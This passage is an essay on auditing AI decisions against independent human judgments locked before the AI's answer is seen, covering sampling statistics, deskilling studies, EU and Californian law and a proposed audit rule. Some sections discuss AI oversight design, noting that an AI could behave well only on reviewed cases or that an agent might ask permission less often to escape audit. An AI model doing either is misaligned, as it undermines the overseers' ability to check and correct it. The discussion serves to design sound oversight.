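Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a similar random draw, called "counterfactual oversight", for training AI systems rather than auditing them. The Future of Life Institute's grant summary *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023) describes a system whose behaviour depends on "what a human operator would have done if they had been involved".

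In one version, each decision has a small random chance, perhaps 1 in 100,000, of going to a person, who reviews the case and gives feedback, which can arrive long afterwards. Whether or not a case is reviewed, the system predicts what the person would say if asked and uses that prediction to decide. The reviewed cases become training data. Because the system can't distinguish these cases in advance, it can't learn to behave well only on them.

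An audit needs the same unpredictability but many more human calls. If the insurer collected a human call on one claim in 100,000, it would need about 68 million claims to get the 683 calls required for a fairly precise estimate.

Training on officers' calls is meant to make the AI more like the officers, while an audit is meant to measure how much the two differ and, if possible, determine which is right. An AI that copied the officers perfectly would have a disagreement rate of zero and make all their mistakes. If the insurer uses locked calls for training, it needs new claims for the next audit, because the AI may have learned the answers to the old ones.

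### A worked example

In this invented example, the insurer draws 1,000 claims, and a senior panel later determines the right decision on each without knowing who gave which answer.

| | Officer right | Officer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 720 | 110 |
| AI wrong | 90 | 80 |

The AI and the officers' independent calls agree on 800 claims, and both are right on 720 of them. They differ on the other 200, where the AI is right on 110 and the officers on 90. The AI is therefore right on 830 of the 1,000 claims (83.0%), and the officers on 810 (81.0%). The AI makes 170 mistakes, and the officers would have caught 90 of them.

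Suppose the insurer has no locked calls and asks the officers afterwards. If they have learned the outcomes, they might say they would have been right on 40% of the 110 claims where only they were wrong, which adds 44 correct answers. If they have seen only the AI's answers, they might give the AI's answer as their own on 40% of all 200 disagreements. They would then gain 44 correct answers where the AI was right and lose 36 where it was wrong.

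| | Locked calls | Reports after learning outcomes | Reports after seeing the AI's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy | 83.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Officers' apparent accuracy | 81.0% | 85.4% | 81.8% |
| Disagreement rate | 20.0% | 15.6% | 12.0% |
| AI mistakes the officers seem to catch | 90 | 90 | 54 |

Knowing the outcomes reverses the ranking, so the officers appear to beat the AI. Seeing the AI's answers barely changes the officers' accuracy, so a manager who looked only at accuracy would think little had gone wrong. But it makes them miss 36 of the 90 AI mistakes they would otherwise have caught.

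Knowing the outcomes could inflate the officers' results more than the table shows, because the officers also made 80 of the same mistakes as the AI. If they "corrected" 40% of those too, their apparent accuracy would be 88.6%, and they would seem to catch 122 of the AI's mistakes.

A shift of 40% is large, and I chose it only to make the effects easy to see.

 

The ranking would reverse if knowing the outcomes corrected more than 20 of the 110 errors, or about 18%. The Wisconsin bail trial of Ben-Michael and colleagues offers a real comparison for the AI's influence. Showing the judge the recommendation cut the disagreement rate by about 19%. The same proportional drop would lower the insurer's disagreement rate from 20% to about 16% and the number of caught mistakes from 90 to about 73.

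### How many claims to audit

For a simple random sample, the number of claims needed to estimate a disagreement rate is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

where p is the expected rate, E is the margin of error, and 1.96 gives 95% confidence. For a rate of 20% and a margin of three percentage points, n = 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0009, or 683 claims. Halving the margin to 1.5 points would take four times as many. The total number of claims hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample, so 683 is about right whether the insurer handles 50,000 claims a year or five million.

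The formula assumes that the calls are independent, but calls by the same officer tend to be similar. Suppose ten officers each judge about 68 of the claims, and the correlation between calls by the same officer is 0.02. The 683 calls then provide only as much evidence about the insurer's staff in general as about 290 independent calls would, and the margin grows from 3 points to 4.6. It is better to have many officers judge a few claims each.

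Questions about the AI's mistakes need larger samples, because the AI is wrong on only some of the claims. In the worked example, officers caught 90 of 170 mistakes, or 53%, with a margin of about 7.5 points. If the AI were wrong on only 2% of claims, a sample of 683 would contain about 14 mistakes, too few to estimate the officers' catch rate with much precision.

### Testing which is more accurate

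The AI's lead of two points could be luck. Because the AI and the officers judged the same claims, the usual check is McNemar's test, which *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating clinical AI, describes as suited to comparing two classifiers on one dataset. The test ignores claims where both were right or both were wrong, since those can't favour either side. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give the basic formula:

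z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Here b is the number of claims on which only the AI was right, and c is the number on which only the officer was right. With b = 110 and c = 90, z = 20 / √200 = 1.41, and p is about 0.16. If the two were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in six. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.8 points in the officers' favour to 4.8 points in the AI's, so the insurer can't yet conclude that either is better or that they are equal.

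The choice of version of the test matters in small samples. Fagerland and colleagues compared five versions in 9,595 scenarios and advise against the "exact" one, which is so conservative that it often misses real differences. They recommend the mid-p test, a modified version whose false alarm rate never exceeded 5% in those scenarios.

The insurer needs far more claims to have a good chance of confirming a small difference. *Diagnostic and therapeutic yield of a patient-controlled portable EEG device*, the protocol for a study of home brain monitoring, calculates that 433 patients would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two methods if they disagreed on 20% of patients, split 13% to 7%. With the insurer's split of 11% to 9%, the same calculation gives about 3,900 claims.

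If the calls are contaminated, a larger sample would only make the insurer more certain of the wrong answer. In the version where officers also "corrected" mistakes they shared with the AI, the officers alone seem to be right on 122 claims and the AI alone on 66. McNemar's test then gives p below 0.001, even though the officers have no real lead.

### How often two officers disagree

To interpret a disagreement rate of 20% between the AI and the officers, the insurer also needs to know how often two officers disagree with each other. If they disagree on 15% of claims, having two officers judge each of about 545 claims would measure that rate to within three percentage points.

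Some agreement is also due to chance. In the bail trial, the judge chose release without cash bail in 75% of the cases where the recommendation was hidden, and the algorithm recommended it in 64%. If their decisions had been unrelated, they would still have agreed about 57% of the time. They agreed on 70%, only about 13 percentage points more. Likewise, two officers who each approved 90% of claims at random would agree on 82% of them.

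*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the comparison between people into a formal test for researchers who use AI to label data. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the AI or that person agrees better with the others. Suppose the AI and officers A and B approve a claim, but officer C refuses it. When the test leaves out C, the AI wins because it agrees with both remaining officers and C agrees with neither. When the test leaves out A, the AI and A tie because both agree with B and disagree with C.

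The test repeats this over all the claims, with a small allowance for the AI's lower cost. The AI passes if it does significantly better than at least half of the people. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three people and 50 to 100 items. At least one AI model passed on nine of their ten datasets.

Their method needs the same people to judge every item, which rarely happens in an insurer's office. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. The test takes three human judgments on each item, replaces one at random with the AI's, and checks whether agreement within the group falls by more than a set margin. The default margin allows disagreement, corrected for chance, to rise by a tenth. About 100 items were often enough for the test. With a standard prompt, AI models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 95 when each model used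 the best of five prompting methods.

The insurer's AI would probably fail. If officers disagree with one another on 15% of claims and with the AI on 20%, replacing one of three officers with the AI raises the average disagreement between pairs from 15% to (15 + 20 + 20) / 3 = 18.3%, an increase of more than a fifth. Yet in the worked example this AI is slightly more accurate than the officers. When officers share a mistake, an AI that avoids it disagrees with all of them. An AI could also pass easily if the insurer compared it with careless officers. These tests measure whether an AI can stand in for a typical member of a group, and Omar and colleagues intend theirs for tasks where human judgment defines the right answer.

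### When nobody knows the right answer

The disagreement rate limits the possible error rates and the gap in accuracy, even when the correct answers are unknown. When two sides differ on a yes-or-no decision with one right answer, exactly one of them is wrong. The AI and the officers differ on 200 of 1,000 claims, so they must make at least 200 mistakes between them, an average error rate of at least 10%. Their accuracy can't differ by more than 20 percentage points. If two officers differ on 15% of claims, officers must be wrong at least 7.5% of the time on average.

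The AI and the officers can agree and both be wrong, as they are on 80 claims in the worked example. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be wrong on only about 32, but some claims mislead both.

If the insurer can afford a panel to settle some claims, it should start with the disagreements. The panel can find out which side is more accurate by judging only those 200 claims, because the claims both sides agreed on add equally to both scores. The panel also needs a random sample of the 800 agreed claims to estimate how many mistakes both sides missed. In a sample of 100, it should expect to find about ten such mistakes.

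### Outcomes that depend on the decision

Sometimes the insurer can learn the right answer only by paying the claim and investigating it later. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives an example from lending, where researchers found that testing an algorithm only on approved applicants misrepresents its accuracy for all applicants.

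Suppose the officers' calls take effect in the worked example. Among the 200 disagreements, officers paid 120 claims that the AI would have refused. Investigators find that 70 of these were valid and 50 were false, so the AI was right about 50. The officers refused the other 80 claims, which the AI would have paid, and nobody knows how many of those were valid. The AI may have been right about none of them or all of them, so its accuracy could be anywhere from 10 points below the officers' to 6 points above.

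That range reflects the real uncertainty, but it is wide. It narrows when the AI and the officers disagree less often on claims with unknown outcomes. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated similar ranges from the bail trial's interim data, and they were narrow enough to show that the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge, in particular by demanding cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it.

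A different question is whether officers make fewer mistakes when they see the AI's answer, and random assignment can resolve it exactly. For example, the insurer could hide the AI's answer on 1,000 random claims and show it on another 1,000.

| | AI's answer hidden | AI's answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims paid | 700 | 680 |
| False claims paid | 60 | 50 |
| Valid claims refused | Unknown | Unknown, but 20 more |

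The two random groups should contain about the same number of valid claims, apart from chance. If officers paid 20 fewer valid claims in the group where they saw the AI's answer, they must have refused 20 more. Showing the answer therefore prevented 10 wrong payments and caused 20 wrong refusals, although nobody knows the total number of wrong refusals in either group. That is worthwhile only if a wrong refusal matters less than half as much as a wrong payment. In the bail trial, the judge made mistakes at about the same overall rate with the recommendation as without it.

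The insurer could narrow the range for the AI alone by assuming that paid and refused claims with similar files were equally likely to be valid. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that exact answers are possible if cases with and without a known outcome are alike after accounting for the recorded facts. The assumption fails if an officer refused a claim because the customer sounded evasive on the phone and the file doesn't mention it.

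An experiment is more convincing. *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs* points out that two medical tests should lead to the same treatment when they give the same result, so only patients with conflicting results can fare differently. In *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate*, Elzner, Pepić and colleagues (2025) describe a design that uses this fact. Every patient has both tests, and if the results conflict, researchers choose at random which one to follow. The FOAM trial did this with two ways of checking infertile women's fallopian tubes, and counted how many women had a pregnancy that led to a live birth.

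Such trials can be large. Elzner and colleagues calculated that a hypothetical follow-up to FOAM would need 780 women with conflicting results to detect a difference of ten points. They expected only 8.4% of women to have conflicting results, so the trial would need 9,286 women in total.

The insurer could fairly easily run half of this experiment by paying a random selection of the claims that the AI would pay and the officer would refuse, and then investigating them. That costs money but harms no customer. The other half, refusing claims at random when an officer would have paid them, would be much harder to defend.

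### Missing calls

A random draw gives a fair sample only if officers judge the claims it selects. METR (2026) ran into this problem when it repeated its early-2025 trial of software developers with newer AI tools. The new experiment began in August 2025, and tasks were again randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

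Between 30% and 50% of surveyed developers held back some tasks, and others declined to take part at all because they didn't want to work without AI. One participant avoided tasks that would take 20 hours without AI but only two with it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

If developers hold back some tasks before the draw, the comparison remains fair for the other tasks, but the result applies only to those. Suppose every task takes equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of the tasks and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving across all tasks is 25%. If developers hold back half of the tasks where AI helps, those tasks make up only a third of the experiment, and the measured saving falls to about 17%.

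Dropping tasks after random assignment is worse because it makes the two groups different. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when METR had forbidden AI. If they gave up on the hardest ones, the remaining unaided tasks would be easier on average than the AI-assisted ones, making AI look less useful than it was.

METR estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers (interval: 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the new developers (interval: 15% shorter to 9% longer). METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size. The recorded times were also doubtful for developers who worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

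An insurer has one advantage over METR, because customers submit the claims and officers can't hold any back before the draw. But officers can still skip claims that are selected. Suppose they judge 600 of 683 selected claims and disagree with the AI on 120. The insurer might report a disagreement rate of 120 / 600 = 20%. If it includes the 83 skipped claims, the rate could be anywhere from 120 / 683 = 18% to 203 / 683 = 30%. The true rate is probably above 20%, since officers are more likely to skip difficult claims, where disagreement is most likely.

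The insurer should therefore keep every selected claim in the total and record why any call is missing. It can also have other officers judge a random sample of the skipped claims. METR's plans for later experiments include giving everyone fixed tasks, running shorter and more intensive trials, and possibly paying more. The insurer could similarly set aside paid time for independent calls so that officers don't have to fit them around their normal work.

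### When the officers themselves change

Even complete, uncontaminated calls come from officers who have worked with the AI, and that experience may have made them worse at judging claims without it.

A study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues suggests that this can happen quickly. The study, which Zhou (2025) summarises in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

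The study was observational, so the AI may not have caused the drop. The patients examined before and after differed in sex and in how often they were sedated, and it is unclear whether the centres assigned all the later unaided examinations at random. Zhou also notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, but the difference was not statistically significant.

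*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence on whether doctors keep their unaided skill, but a Norwegian trial is also relevant. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and counted those in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

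| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the team found no significant change between the first and last periods in either group. AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. The trial was too small to rule out a modest loss of skill, and the less experienced doctors had gained more than a year of practice by the end, which could hide such a loss.

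Both studies may be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill might fade once people stop using the AI. An insurer's officers would be like the Polish doctors, since they would judge a few claims on their own while using the AI on the rest.

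A loss of skill could also bias the results of a randomised trial. The Polish team suggested that doctors in the control groups of earlier trials might have become less attentive through using AI on other patients, which would make the AI look more helpful than it was. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. A six-point drop like the one in Poland would explain most of that gap, but nobody has shown that such a drop occurred in those trials. The Polish team described its study as a source of hypotheses, not firm conclusions, in its reply to van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

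Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately. An insurer that also wants to know whether its staff have changed needs a third baseline, from before it introduced the AI. With invented figures, and the AI at 83%, the three might look like this:

| Human baseline | Where it comes from | Accuracy | AI's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers before the AI | A silent trial before launch | 84% | 1 point behind |
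| Today's officers without the AI | Independent calls on a random sample | 81% | 2 points ahead |
| Today's officers with the AI | Final decisions in normal use | 86% | 3 points behind |

An insurer that published only the middle comparison could truthfully say that its AI was more accurate than its staff. Readers wouldn't learn that the staff used to be more accurate than the AI, or that staff and AI together are still more accurate than the AI alone.

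The insurer should compare the first baseline with the third to decide whether introducing the AI improved its service, and the AI with the third baseline to decide whether the officers can be removed. The second baseline shows how well officers would cope if the AI failed tomorrow.

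## What a deployment audit could require

An insurer has little reason to publish all three baselines voluntarily if one makes its AI look bad, but a law could require it to. Existing rules on automated decisions require logs and human oversight, but those covered below don't require overseers to record their own view before seeing the AI's answer.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff or banks use to decide who can borrow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows the start date for most of these uses moving from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes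 the delay to late technical standards and national supervisory arrangements.

Three articles of the Act affect human oversight. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to record events automatically so that people can trace how they worked. *Article 14* (European Commission) requires developers to design these systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, override its output, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

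The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the systems' logs for at least six months. Financial institutions instead keep their logs under the record-keeping rules of financial law. Six months may be too short for an audit, since a customer's appeal can take longer.

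The Act comes closest to requiring independent calls in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control, and the log must identify them. But both people see the system's proposed match first, so their calls aren't independent of it. The log doesn't have to show whether either person would have made the same match without the system.

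None of the three articles requires a person to record a decision before seeing the system's output, so a company could comply with all of them and have years of logs that contain no independent human judgments.

The water-damage claim would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, which in insurance cover only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude home and motor insurance, as well as systems that decide whether a health insurance claim is valid or how much to pay. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026).

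The European actuaries' association, AAE (2025), told the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, that automated claims handling may pose significant risks. EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) explains how existing insurance law applies to AI that isn't high-risk, including in claims. EIOPA expects insurers to keep records, provide human oversight and monitor the AI's results, with audits where appropriate, all in proportion to the risk. But the opinion creates no new requirements, and an insurer could meet these expectations without asking an officer for an independent judgment.

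### Human involvement in other laws

A test in European data-protection law is more relevant to the claims officer. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. Under 2018 guidance from European regulators, a company can't avoid this rule by adding a token human step. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

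Independent judgments could help show whether human review is more than a token step. Suppose officers working alone disagree with the AI on 20% of claims but overrule it on only 1% in normal use. Either the AI's answers persuade them or they approve its decisions without much thought. The insurer would need to find out which, but it wouldn't know to look if it had only the 1% figure.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in effect since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting an AI alone deny care as medically unnecessary. A doctor or another qualified professional must decide, taking account of the patient's own circumstances. The state's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, define human involvement in more detail. The person must know how to interpret the technology's output, review it along with other relevant information,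 and have the authority to change the decision, so an exposed call can meet the definition.

None of these European or Californian rules requires a person to record a dated judgment before seeing the AI's answer. Other countries or industries may have such a rule. The closest precedent is still the US cancer registry, which made payment for a scan depend on a plan filed in advance.

### A model rule

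The rule in this table is a proposal, not existing law. Forecasters and medical researchers have used many of its parts separately, but no study has tested them together.

| Part of the rule | Proposed requirement |
|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Decisions about a person's money, health, work, home or liberty that an AI makes or recommends, and actions by AI agents that are hard to undo |
| Random share | Enough cases each year to estimate the disagreement rate to within three percentage points |
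| Who makes the call | Someone chosen at random from the staff who normally decide such cases, but not the person handling this one |
| Information | The file as it stood when the AI decided, and the usual tools except AI |
| Order of display | The file first, then the person's call, and the AI's answer only after the call is locked |
| Lock | An outside service dates both the AI's decision and the person's call |
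| Holder of the records | An outside body runs the draw and keeps the case list, both decisions and their dates |
| Missing calls | Every selected case stays in the total, with a reason for any missing call |
| Figures to publish | Cases selected and judged, disagreement between person and AI and between two people, and mistakes by each side where a panel can determine them |

The rule covers recommendations because otherwise a company could avoid it by having someone click "confirm". The European Commission takes a similar approach to employment in its draft guidelines. A system counts as making decisions even if a manager formally makes them, provided the manager relies significantly on the system's output.

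Under this rule, the independent call can come after the AI acts, as long as the person making it doesn't yet know what the AI decided or how the case turned out. An audit therefore doesn't have to deprive people of useful AI. If an AI finds signs of a stroke on a brain scan, the hospital should act at once. To get its baseline, the hospital can have another radiologist read the same scan the next day, without the AI's marks and without knowing what happened to the patient.

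### The rule at an insurer

Suppose the insurer's AI decides 10,000 claims a month, and the outside body draws 100 of them each month. Over a year, that gives 1,200 independent judgments, enough to estimate a disagreement rate of 20% to within about 2.3 points if many officers share the work. A second officer judges 300 of the same claims to show how often officers disagree with one another. A panel of three then reviews the 240 or so claims where the officer and the AI disagree, plus 100 where they agree.

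If each person needs 20 minutes per file, the cost is:

- first calls: 1,200 × 20 minutes = 400 hours
- second calls: 300 × 20 minutes = 100 hours
- panel: 340 × 3 × 20 minutes = 340 hours

The total is 840 hours, or about half a full-time job. That is 25 seconds for each of the 120,000 claims. The software and the outside body would cost extra.

The burden is heavier for a small insurer. One with 5,000 claims a year would still need about 600 first calls, or 12% of its claims, to reach a margin of three points. With a margin of five points, it would need about 235. A regulator could reasonably allow the wider margin, in line with EIOPA's principle that controls should be proportionate to the risk.

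Customers wouldn't have to wait for the audit, because the AI's decisions would take effect as usual. If the panel later finds that a refusal was wrong, the insurer should pay the claim. The sample also provides evidence about claims outside it. Suppose the panel finds that 3% of the sampled refusals were wrong, and the AI refuses 24,000 claims a year. Then about 720 customers a year don't get money they are owed, and the insurer can identify only the few in its sample. If the mistakes have something in common, such as slow leaks, the insurer can reopen all the refusals of that kind.

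An insurer could also distort the result through its choice of overseers. It can make the AI look good by giving the independent judgments to trainees or allowing two minutes per file, or make its human oversight look good by using its best officers. Choosing at random among the officers who normally decide such claims prevents both distortions, unless the insurer has already replaced most of its experienced staff. It should therefore publish the officers' average experience and the median time they spent on a file.

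Officers may also be careless if they see the calls as extra paperwork, or overcautious if they expect their manager to rank them by the results. Repeating some claims and including some with clear answers can reveal careless work. Paying officers for their time and banning the use of the calls in performance reviews would give them less reason to treat these claims differently from ordinary ones.

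The AI Act may discourage such rankings too. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, an AI system that assesses the quality of employees' work would be high-risk. If the insurer used an AI to grade officers' calls and put the grades in their personnel files, its audit could fall under the high-risk rules even though its claims system does not. A simple program that only counts disagreements probably wouldn't fall under those rules.

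### Recorded disagreement as legal evidence

The insurer's lawyers may object to keeping these records, because a customer who sues over a refused claim would want to show the court that one of the insurer's own officers would have paid it. In the EU, the customer might be able to get the officer's decision by requesting the personal data the insurer holds on them.

A single disagreement is weak evidence that the AI was wrong. In the worked example with 1,000 claims, the AI was right on 110 of the 200 claims where it and the officer disagreed. But a judge or jury might not know that, and the officer's locked "approve" would look bad for the insurer. Publishing the panel's results would help a court decide how much weight to give the disagreement.

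For high-risk systems, measuring mistakes can also create new duties. Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think a system may present a risk, as the Act defines it, must tell the developer and the authorities and stop using it. A company that never checks is less likely to have such a reason. While auditing is voluntary, a careful company can therefore face more legal trouble than a careless competitor with the same AI. If the law required every company to collect the calls, none could gain this advantage by not checking.

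Lawmakers could also protect companies from penalties for disagreement alone. A company would still be liable for wrong decisions and for ignoring a pattern of mistakes. It also shouldn't be able to use the protection to withhold an overseer's judgment from the customer whose claim it concerns, since that customer may have no other evidence.

### An agent that works for hours

An insurance claim has one decision to compare, but an AI agent may take hundreds of actions in a single job. Suppose the insurer has an agent move its customer records to a new database overnight. Over six hours, the agent takes 400 actions and asks permission for 12 of them, such as deleting an old table. A second AI answers most of these requests so that nobody has to stay up. Auditors have to choose which of these decisions a person should judge.

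| What the overseer judges | Question | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A request for permission | Should the agent be allowed to do this? | Actions the agent took without asking |
| A random action from the log | Should the agent have asked first? | Harm from several steps that each look harmless |
| The finished job | Should we accept, correct or undo it? | Damage that the result doesn't reveal |

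Permission requests are the best place to start because each has a yes-or-no answer. The software saves the state of the job when the agent makes each request, so the agent never has to wait for the audit. The next morning, an overseer sees the exact command, the files it would affect and the original instructions, and locks in "allow" or "refuse" before seeing what the second AI decided.

The overseer shouldn't see the agent's explanation of why the action is safe until the call is locked, because that explanation is part of the AI's answer. Even then, the overseer's call is independent only of the second AI, because the request reveals the action the agent proposed. To find out what a person would have done without that suggestion, the insurer could show some overseers the job as it stood just before the request and ask them to choose the next step from a short list.

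Requests from the same job are often alike, so the insurer learns much less from 12 calls on one job than from 12 calls on different jobs. If it collects 12 calls from each of 200 jobs, and calls within a job have a correlation of 0.3, the 2,400 calls provide only as much evidence as about 560 unrelated ones. The insurer would learn more with less work by drawing one request from each of 683 jobs.

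An audit of requests alone would also reward an agent for asking less often. In the database example, the audit would leave out the 388 of 400 actions that the agent took without asking. The insurer therefore needs a random sample of those actions too. If overseers check 300 such actions across many jobs and find none that needed permission, the true share could still be as high as about 1%, with 95% confidence. That would be almost four actions per job, possibly including the deletion of a backup.

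People may not be able to judge such actions. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) argues that some systems work too fast for people to supervise in real time, and that others are too poorly understood. One example it gives is AI that changes the code of a complex system, where even the developers often don't know what a change will do. Saving the job's state solves the speed problem because the overseer can take an hour over a decision the agent made in a second. But the extra time won't help an overseer who doesn't understand the code. For such jobs, automated tests and a trial run on a copy of the database may be better checks than an overseer's opinion.

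### Who should hold the records

Keeping the records with the insurer would be cheapest, and the insurer already has the files. But it also has the most to gain if an embarrassing record goes missing. Timestamps make it hard to alter a judgment unnoticed, but the insurer could still leave judgments unopened, change its definition of disagreement or never publish the result.

Existing reports on AI tests suggest that companies shouldn't be left to choose what to disclose. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 AI models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers had nothing to check it against. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases, though legitimate differences in method could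 explain some of these gaps.

Ghosh and colleagues also looked at results reported by both a model's developer and an outside party. The outside reports included 16.6% of the fields needed to repeat the test, and the developers' reports included none. These results are benchmark scores, not audits of real decisions, but an insurer reporting on its own AI would have similar incentives. Because the outside reports also left out most of the information, an independent holder would still need a fixed list of figures to publish.

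A regulator could demand records and apply the same definitions to every insurer. Customers could then compare companies, which they can't do if each one counts disagreements in its own way. But insurers might discourage officers from disagreeing if they feared that the regulator would treat every disagreement as an offence. Regulators may also lack the staff. The EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because national authorities weren't ready.

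The insurer could also let an independent assessment firm work inside the company, with access to its systems and staff, and publish its own reports. In return, the insurer would probably want the right to redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Those rights would need limits. A company could remove a customer's name without doing harm, but removing the number of missing calls could make a poor result look good. It might also ask for a delay until it had replaced the AI, and then dismiss the findings as out of date. Before the first draw, the contract should list the figures that the company can't redact and set a publication date. Even then, an assessor that needs the company's permission to keep working there has a reason not to upset it.

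The work is probably best divided between an independent assessor and the regulator. The assessor would run the draw, hold the records and publish the results. The regulator would set the definitions, approve the assessor and be able to inspect the records. Neither would routinely need customers' files, which may contain medical or bank details. The insurer could keep the files and give the assessor a hash of each one, so that the assessor could later check whether the officer had judged the right version.

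### What the published report should contain

An audit report could borrow much of its format from standards for AI testing. The summary checklist of the *STREAM (ChemBio)* standard covers the people in a human baseline but has no separate item for whether they had seen the AI's answers, probably because the standard is for benchmarks, where people normally haven't seen them. For an insurer, such an item would be one of the most important on the checklist.

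STREAM also calls for developers to state what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong, and whether they registered those conditions in advance. Before the first draw, the insurer could commit to stop using its AI for water damage claims if the panel found more than 5% of those refusals wrong. Without that commitment, managers could see an error rate of 6% and then set the limit at 7%. The standard also recommends reporting notable disagreements about what the results mean, which would let an assessor record its objections if the insurer played down a bad result.

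Some details are too sensitive to publish. An insurer that revealed exactly which false claims its AI had missed would help fraudsters. STREAM proposes giving dangerous information to an independent third party, which provides a statement for the public report. The assessor could likewise confirm how many false claims the insurer's AI had paid without describing them.

A report written after the audit can't by itself prove what the insurer decided beforehand. Ghosh and colleagues leave decisions made before a test to other records, such as preregistrations, and link to those records from their cards. An insurer's report should likewise link to the dated audit plan and explain any departures from it. The assessor's contract should require the assessor to compare the report with the plan, a check that journals often failed to make for clinical trials.

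### When people are no longer good judges

The strongest objection to the model rule is that it may become useless as AI improves. If an AI is right on almost every claim where it and an officer disagree, the officer's independent call mostly reveals the officer's mistakes. Requiring thousands of such calls would waste time, and a company might be tempted to change good AI decisions to match the officers' calls.

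Even a person who could find the mistakes may stop looking for them. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Article 14 for not dealing with an "accuracy-trust paradox", in which people trust a more accurate system more and so are less likely to notice when it fails. An independent call avoids part of this problem because the officer has no AI answer to trust, but it can't replace knowledge the officer doesn't have.

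Manheim and Homewood distinguish reviewers who make occasional slips from those who don't understand the system well enough to recognise a certain kind of failure. More review can catch the slips, but not failures that none of the reviewers can recognise. For example, if ten officers lack the engineering knowledge to tell a slow leak from a burst pipe, adding an eleventh who also lacks it won't help.

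The rule should therefore let a company stop collecting independent calls for a type of decision once they no longer help to find mistakes. It could allow this after two years in which officers were right in fewer than 5% of their disagreements with the AI. In the worked example, they were right in 45%, so their calls were still useful. The test needs evidence such as an engineer's inspection or a later investigation, not just the opinion of other officers, because a panel with the same gaps in its knowledge could approve the AI's mistakes too.

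A company that stopped using a human baseline would need another check. STREAM asks developers who don't use one to explain why it wouldn't be suitable or feasible, and to offer a different comparison. The insurer could compare the AI's decisions with engineers' inspections of a random sample of damaged homes. It could also slip some refusals it knows to be wrong into the officers' normal work and count how many they catch.

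If officers caught only 12 of 100 planted mistakes, their approval would be a weak safeguard. They could catch an even smaller share of the AI's own mistakes, which are probably harder to spot than the ones an insurer knows how to plant. The insurer might still keep the officers to explain decisions to customers or take responsibility for them, but it shouldn't tell a regulator that their approval protects customers from the AI's mistakes.
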